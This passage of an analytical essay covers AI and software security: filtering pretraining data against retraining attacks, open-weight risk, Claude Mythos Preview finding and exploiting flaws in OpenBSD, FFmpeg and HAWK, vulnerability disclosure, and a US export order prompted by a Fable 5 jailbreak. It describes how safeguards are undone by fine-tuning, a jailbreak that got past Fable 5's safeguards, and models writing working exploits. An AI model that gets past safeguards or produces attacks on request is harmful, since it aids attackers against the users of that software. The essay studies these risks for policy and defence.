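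The 305 million tokens amount to only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little cost. They think finding good material would be harder, since the data and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce. As a precaution, they did not publish their dataset of filtered text. This is awkward for people who want models to be fully open, because an attacker could use a complete record of what a developer removed to work out what to put back.

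A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models could find the answer. An additional defence applied after training blocked this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. They note that someone who can find the right documents could read them without a model, although a model might still save that person a lot of time. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for general habits, such as writing abuse.

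Rathi and Radford refined the approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) by removing individual tokens, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise useful documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extended filtering to models that work with proteins instead of words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

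Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. They added small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time, while modules for other subjects stay off. The output of a layer is

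h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + …

where E₁ is the general part of the layer, E₂ might be the virology module, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Setting m₂ to 0 removes most of what the model learned about virology. Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and those with a module removed behaved much like models that had never seen the filtered text.

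Removing a module removes only part of the ability. In a small experiment with children's stories, a model without the module for one topic still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model did 61% of the way through its training. A filtered model matched the ordinary model at 65%. Stories on different topics have a lot in common. Roland and colleagues also tested only a limited attacker, with about half a million tokens for retraining, and expected a better-equipped one to recover some of the missing ability.

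A developer could use this method to publish the general part of a model and give the virology module only to approved laboratories. The module would be the closest thing in an open-weight model to the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle, except that the developer could not replace it if it leaked.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the text they had filtered out. They tested the method on medicine, a harmless subject. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from 3 times in their smallest model to 20 times in the largest. This trend is encouraging, but 2.09 million tokens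 is only about 0.01% of the original training text.

It is also odd that their filtered model recovered after 100,000 tokens when O'Brien's models withstood 305 million. Much of the difference is probably due to how the two studies measured recovery. Theirs measured how well the model predicted medical papers, which can improve partly because the model picks up their style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular facts.

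*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences but adds that researchers do not yet know which training text produces which abilities. That problem is likely to be worse for hacking than for virology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but a model cannot become good at writing and repairing software without learning a lot about how software fails.

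### Marginal risk and the beginner in the laboratory

Since no safeguard is reliable, much of the case for releasing a model depends on its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it. They reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found that six left some steps incomplete. The table applies the steps to one threat, a beginner who wants to make a known virus.

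| Step | Application to the beginner |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone with little laboratory experience follows a model's instructions |
| Existing risk | Papers, textbooks and videos already explain many of the techniques |
| Existing defences | The work needs equipment, materials and practised hands, and suppliers can refuse suspicious orders |
| Evidence of added risk | Compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet |
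| Ease of new defences | A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch |
| Uncertainty | Models improve, and people get better at using them |

Most of the early evidence on added risk came from written tests. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead studied 153 people in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus, and had to work out which materials they needed.

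The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

AI users did better at some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

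Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore does not show that AI was useless to beginners, though it does make a very large effect unlikely for models of that period.

The results contrast with those of written tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform experts with doctorates at solving laboratory problems. But a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

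The trial is a fairly good guide to what gpt-oss could have offered a beginner in 2025, since the AI group could use o3, but not to what the much more capable open models of late 2026 could offer. It also leaves out people with some training, who belong to Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" and may gain more than beginners or experts. Because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, participants avoided several obstacles that a real attacker would face.

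### Small additions to a rising baseline

People who favour open release can argue from this evidence that a new model adds little to what an attacker could already do with the internet and earlier models. The benefits of open release are often easier to see. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on phones without a signal. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh such benefits against added risk.

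The trouble is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose every new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available, and developers consider any increase below 10% acceptable. They will release all of them, and after fifteen releases

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

An attacker then has twice as much help, though no single release added much. Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and wrote that developers should consider absolute risk as well, so that small increases do not add up to a high or critical level in open models. They also warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

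Each developer can still correctly say that its own restraint would change little as long as its rivals keep publishing. Clinton rejected that argument from encryption exporters in his 1996 order, but encryption spread anyway. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent their gradual increase in released models only if nearly every capable developer observed it, including those in China.

The baseline can also move quickly. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed considerable marginal risk for sexual images of people made without their consent, but little for the automated search for software flaws, for which they knew of no attackers who had used open models. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about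 $1,000 each. The 2024 judgement may well have been right at the time, but a model released because of it could not be withdrawn later.

Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, take a middle position and would let developers release more as they demonstrate that a model is safe. This seems sensible, but it requires tests that predict what people will do with a model after changing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer.

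### The gap between open and closed models in late 2026

How far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones determines how soon people can use an ability without the filters and monitoring that companies now place on it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this method the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and Kimi's had grown from 64 days when its weights came out in November.

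Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open model.

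Open models are further behind in hacking. In July 2026, Britain's AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months for most of the previous year. In October, Barry used Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap widened.

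Open models can also be much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

AISI regards the three-to-seven-month gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Software makers have traditionally had about that long to fix a reported flaw, but they know which flaw to fix. A hospital that learns what a closed model can do has to guess which of its systems will be exposed when an open model catches up. AI companies also have stronger unreleased models, so they could warn defenders of their choosing earlier.

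## Claude Mythos Preview: AI as the reviewer of public code

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave some defenders an early warning of this kind. It had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it gave selected organisations access without releasing the model to the public. Its researchers had run Mythos Preview on open-source programs in the previous weeks, some of them decades old. In effect they were testing the many-eyes claim again, because any flaw the model found in old public code was one that earlier readers had missed or kept to themselves.

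### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method. They put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Many copies then worked in parallel, each reading a different file, guessing at a flaw and running the program to test the guess. A final copy filtered out reports of flaws too obscure to matter.

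One target was OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system whose record Ozment and Schechter had studied. The flaw was in the code that tracks data sent over a network. The sender numbers every byte, and the receiver reports which ones arrived. If bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 arrive, OpenBSD notes a hole from 11 to 14 and resends those bytes. OpenBSD's developers added this feature in 1998. Their code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but didn't check the start.

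That omission is usually harmless. But byte numbers go back to zero after about 4.3 billion, so OpenBSD has to compare them rather like hours on a clock. It subtracts one number from the other and treats a difference of half the full range or more as negative. Imagine a smaller system whose numbers go back to zero after 99, so that a difference of 50 or more counts as negative. An attacker now reports a range that starts at 61:

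61 − 11 = 50, which counts as −50, so 61 is before the hole

61 − 20 = 41, so 61 is after the last byte received

Because 61 appears to be before the hole, OpenBSD deletes the hole, the only one on its list. Because 61 also appears to be after the last byte, OpenBSD then tries to attach a new hole to the end of the now-empty list, and the machine crashes. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way repeatedly.

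A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to decode video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table showing which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The number 65,535 marks an empty entry. Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, but an attacker can make one with 65,536, and one of those slices then gets the number that means "empty". FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of the picture and writes outside its own memory. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily build a working attack from it. They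 spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg, and these runs also found other flaws.

Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, or feeding a program millions of random files and waiting for it to crash. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. They missed it because a random file will practically never contain a frame with 65,536 slices. Someone reading the code who notices that the table holds smaller numbers than the slice counter can work out which number is dangerous.

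### Why earlier readers missed the flaws

Anyone could read this code the whole time the flaws were in it. The OpenBSD flaw existed for nearly all of the seven and a half years that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it could not appear in their data because nobody had reported it. It lasted about ten times as long as their minimum estimate of the median flaw's lifetime.

Open Source Security's claim that nobody had been reading the code is probably true of most open-source projects but too harsh on OpenBSD and FFmpeg. OpenBSD's developers were known for checking their code, and academics have written papers on how to fuzz programs like FFmpeg. Skilled attention was scarce, however. To find the OpenBSD flaw, somebody had to notice a harmless-looking omission, know how the system compares numbers, and keep going until they saw how two seemingly impossible conditions could hold at once. Few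 people can do this, and fewer will do it for every file in an operating system. Anthropic could pay for a thousand attempts because each run cost less than $20.

Anthropic chose which examples to publicise and had a commercial interest in impressing people. The developers fixed both flaws, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. The examples are weaker evidence of how much better Mythos Preview was than other tools.

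Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, was unimpressed at first. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he reports that the model examined 178,000 lines of curl's code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity, and he called the hype around the model "primarily marketing".

But he also wrote that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than older code analysers. Other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview may have found little because those tools had already found the flaws. The result therefore counts against Anthropic's claim that this model was exceptional, but hardly against the idea that AI can review code that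 people don't.

The model improved much more at writing attacks, which the curl scan also didn't test. Anthropic showed its models flaws in an old version of Firefox and asked for working exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it overnight to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit in the morning.

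This makes the many-eyes claim harder to extend to AI, because a model like this could let nearly anyone review public code competently, but could also let nearly anyone break into computers that run the code. Access to source code used to be separate from access to a capable reviewer, since nobody could distribute the skill of a good security researcher, but now a company can distribute that skill or withhold it.

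### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners would search their own programs and the open-source code they relied on for security flaws, and fix them before other companies built similar models.

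The plan depends on timing because, by Anderson's symmetry argument, defenders gain from a faster search only while attackers don't have it too. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run as well, because they can check new code before they ship it. They cite fuzzers, which helped attackers, as people had feared, but are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a fuzzer finds crashes but the attacker still has to turn a crash into an exploit, which used to be the hard part.

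Organisations that could fix their own software did well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. Together, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

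Glasswing also put Anthropic in charge of who could use a defensive tool. Stenberg accepted an offer of access for open-source developers and signed the contract, but the access didn't arrive for weeks, and someone else eventually ran the scan for him. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. The US government had already imposed its own limits through an export order in June.

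### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Anthropic and outside security firms check many of the model's findings before reporting them to the software's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for 22 May, so they can be compared with those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
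|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

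The position is probably somewhat better than that, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make quietly. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some of those may be wrong. But a fix counts as soon as a project releases it, even if nobody has installed it.

Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws by November and judged 6,009 of them valid, or 94.2%. That rate seems hard to reconcile with curl's experience. That month, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects with their consent, sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that his team accepted five. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not even bugs, and one as completely wrong, because the suggested fix would have created the flaw that the report described.

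The two results are closer than they look. Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, and the disagreement was about which problems count as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's rate includes real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those in code that nobody could reach in normal use. The model also tends to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical and agreed with the rating for 62% of them.

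Bruce Schneier (2026) found the early figures suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that hardly any of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. As a partial check, Anthropic publishes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the full description of each finding. When it later publishes the description, anyone can confirm that the two match. A match shows that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash and hasn't changed it since. But until the description is published, the hash gives outsiders no way to check whether the flaw is serious, or even real.

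### The maintainers' workload

Mythos Preview did much more to find flaws than to help volunteers repair them. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Companies working on their own code had less trouble. Customers of an Anthropic security product fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using a less capable model. Anthropic said this was largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

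Besides changing the code, a maintainer also has to confirm the report, judge how serious the flaw is, work out which versions are affected, write a public advisory and agree on a publication date with the person who reported the flaw. Most open-source projects have a single maintainer, as Stenberg says in his talks. In April, Josh Bressers wrote on his blog Open Source Security that such maintainers had to spend all their free time on vulnerability reports, ignore them, or quit. He expected many to quit.

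In 2025, people sent Stenberg so many worthless AI-written reports about curl that he closed the project's reward scheme on 1 February 2026. The reports then improved, which made them harder to deal with. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that most of them were good from March, and that developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, had noticed the same thing.

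One Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. By late October it was getting about ten a day. Some people advised Stenberg to ignore anything that came from AI. He answered in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports were usually correct, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities because of who or what found them would betray curl's users.

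Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week on curl. In *The pressure* (2026) he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He also admitted he was jealous of projects that had once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then got the money to hire full-time engineers. OpenSSL's history after Heartbleed suggests he is right about the funding. Curl had avoided such a disaster through decades of careful work, which gave companies less reason to fund the project.

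On 26 October curl began handling most vulnerabilities in public. Reports of low- or medium-severity flaws now go straight to its public issue tracker, and only reports of more serious ones stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes before release. Security researchers were already using AI models to search for similar mistakes near each announced fix, and he would rather they did so earlier. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

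This is the many-eyes claim in practice, although Stenberg adopted it mainly because his team was exhausted. It may suit curl, which announced no high-severity vulnerabilities between October 2023 and May 2026, but it would be reckless for a project with more dangerous flaws. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the software developer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn public clues into working exploits, so even private handling protects users less than it used to. He recommends faster fixes and releases, which an overworked volunteer can't provide.

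### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, reached the opposite conclusion from Stenberg. After five years as open source, it closed its main code in April. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet argued that AI could now search a public codebase systematically for flaws, citing the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and compared publishing the code to giving burglars the plans of the vault. The company kept a separate version, Cal.diy, open for hobbyists, but said it had since rewritten important parts of its own product, including the code that checks users' identities.

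One reply was that AI auditing makes open source more valuable. Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that if a model keeps finding flaws as long as someone pays for the search, the defender has to outspend the attacker. Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, added that users of an open-source library can share the cost, while a company with private code has to pay for all of it. Willison (2026) discusses Breunig's argument on his blog, and WhyOps reports his reply to Cal.com.

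Suppose attackers will spend $20,000 searching a program for flaws. If 500 companies use the same open library, they can match that by contributing $40 each, while a company with its own private program has to pay the full $20,000 itself.

But a flaw in the shared library also gives an attacker 500 possible victims. If attackers spend 500 times as much, or $10 million, each company's share goes back up to $20,000 and the saving disappears. Attackers probably won't spend quite that much, because the flaw loses much of its value once one victim notices it and the project publishes a fix. The saving also depends on the companies paying their share. For years before Heartbleed, OpenSSL's users could have split the cost of a proper audit, but they mostly didn't. In March 2026, however, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google,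 Microsoft and others.

Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, responded to Cal.com's decision to close its code by promising to keep its own open. daily.dev's *Discourse is not going closed source* summarises a post by co-founder Sam Saffron, who argued that closing the code shuts out people who would help find flaws, while attackers can still probe the running service. Before each release, Discourse has AI models spend several days searching for flaws and prove each one with a failing test before a person looks at it. Saffron also suspected that Cal.com's decision had more to do with competition than security.

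Whatever its motives, Cal.com had a better case for closing its source than its critics allowed. The closed company's advantage that Anderson expected to fade may now last, because the company can use a capable model to review its code as much as its budget allows while keeping the source from attackers. The advantage is larger for an online service like Cal.com, which runs only on its own servers, than for software that customers install, since Mythos Preview can also find flaws in compiled programs. But Cal.com can't recall the code it has already published, and anyone with a copy can search the parts still in use for flaws. Its customers also have to trust that it is auditing the code they can't see.

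### HAWK and public review in cryptography

Open review ought to work better in cryptography than in ordinary software, because breaking a well-known design can make a researcher's career. So an overlooked flaw in cryptography is harder to blame on a shortage of qualified readers.

HAWK was a digital signature method entered in a competition that the US standards agency NIST announced in 2022 to find signatures that would remain secure against quantum computers. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher guiding it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the work.

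HAWK, like one of Goldwasser's undetectable backdoors, relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices (grids of points). Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in a lattice would make an attack easier, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Several copies of the model worked on the problem and exchanged messages. One copy considered the crucial idea and rejected it as unworkable, but another kept going and found the symmetry. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction of

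2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times

Larger versions were still impractical to break. But users would have had to double the length of their keys to restore the security they expected, and short keys were one of HAWK's attractions.

The same project sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack did not threaten AES itself. At first the model wrote that there was nothing to find in such a thoroughly studied design, and its operator had to tell it to keep looking for new ideas. People probably make the same mistake, because a design's reputation for having survived scrutiny discourages them from examining it again.

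Good cryptographers studied HAWK for two years and still missed an important weakness. But open review also worked, because HAWK's designers had published a full specification that the model could study along with the earlier research, and the weakness came to light before anyone used HAWK to protect anything. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack in July, with code that demonstrates it.

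The code matters because other people can run it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that anybody can check whether such an attack recovers a key. The AES result was much harder to confirm. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Here too, AI had made discovery easier and left the checking to people. Green was still fairly optimistic. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was in the middle of choosing new ones.

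### The weaknesses withheld in December 2026

On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

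They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public but recommended that everyone move quickly to the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies rescheduled their own switch, which had been several years away, for the first half of 2027.

The different treatment of HAWK is easy to defend. Nobody depended on it, so publishing the attack set back its designers' work somewhat but did not harm the public. The December weaknesses affect cryptography in use, which no single company can replace with an update. Many organisations will need years to change their cryptography, longer than the few months that coordinated disclosure usually allows. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, publishing the method now would help attackers well before most defenders could finish the repair.

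Announcing the danger without publishing the method may still speed up the response. Software companies used to dismiss vague warnings as theoretical, but this one is harder to dismiss because the government supports it and two companies have changed their own plans at some expense.

Withholding the method has drawbacks, though. A bank can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Cryptographers outside the small group with access can't confirm the attacks or look for related ones. They also can't test the claim that the new standards don't share the weakness, which is the claim that matters most to anyone about to adopt them. If the attacks are practical, the companies could recover a key chosen by an outsider, which would prove the attacks work without revealing the method. But this would reveal which algorithm is vulnerable, and it wouldn't help anyone check the new standards.

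The companies defended their research by pointing out that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them. They also cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both points are good reasons to look for weaknesses, but they do little to justify secrecy, because a cipher earns public trust only when the public learns the results of attempts to break it.

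Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle the matter, because the algorithms are still public and the secret is a way to break them. That secret is unlikely to last, since anyone with a good enough model can study the same mathematics, and the companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Secrecy will have been worthwhile if banks, hospitals and governments, which don't know how long they have, replace the weak algorithms before someone else finds the attacks.

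## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models: encryption law applied to AI

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview. In June 2026 the US government took that decision away from the company for two newer models, using the export law it had once applied to encryption. The government already had an export rule on AI models but wasn't enforcing it.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

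In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. BIS had written the encryption rules under its earlier name, the Bureau of Export Administration. Most of the new rule concerned chips. But it also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list for the first time, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains.

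The control applied to models whose training had taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it used roughly

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is a bit over a third of the limit. Llama would have been exempt anyway, because the rule did not control published weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the threshold would therefore rise as developers published larger models. If somebody released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, companies could export a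 closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence.

The exemption for published weights closely resembles the 2000 rule that let programmers post encryption source code online. Closed models weaker than those anyone can download are also exempt, since there is little point in controlling them. This exemption goes further than Clinton's 1996 order, which made no allowance for foreign equivalents.

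The two exemptions had different reasons, though. By 2000 strong encryption had been spreading for nearly a decade, and officials had more or less given up trying to stop it. In 2025 BIS exempted open weights because it judged that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The word "currently" left room to change the rule for a more dangerous model. Oddly, the exemption also meant that a company could avoid the need for a licence to send weights to one foreign customer by publishing them for everyone.

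Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found a year later that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, although many accounts treat the announcement as its end. Commerce formally repealed it only in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

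### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to some Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known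 American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

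On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. This permission also covered their foreign employees, according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What prompted the order

Both sides agree that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how much it mattered and whether Anthropic had refused to deal with it.

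The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the White House then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* gave a slightly different account, in which the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

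Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.

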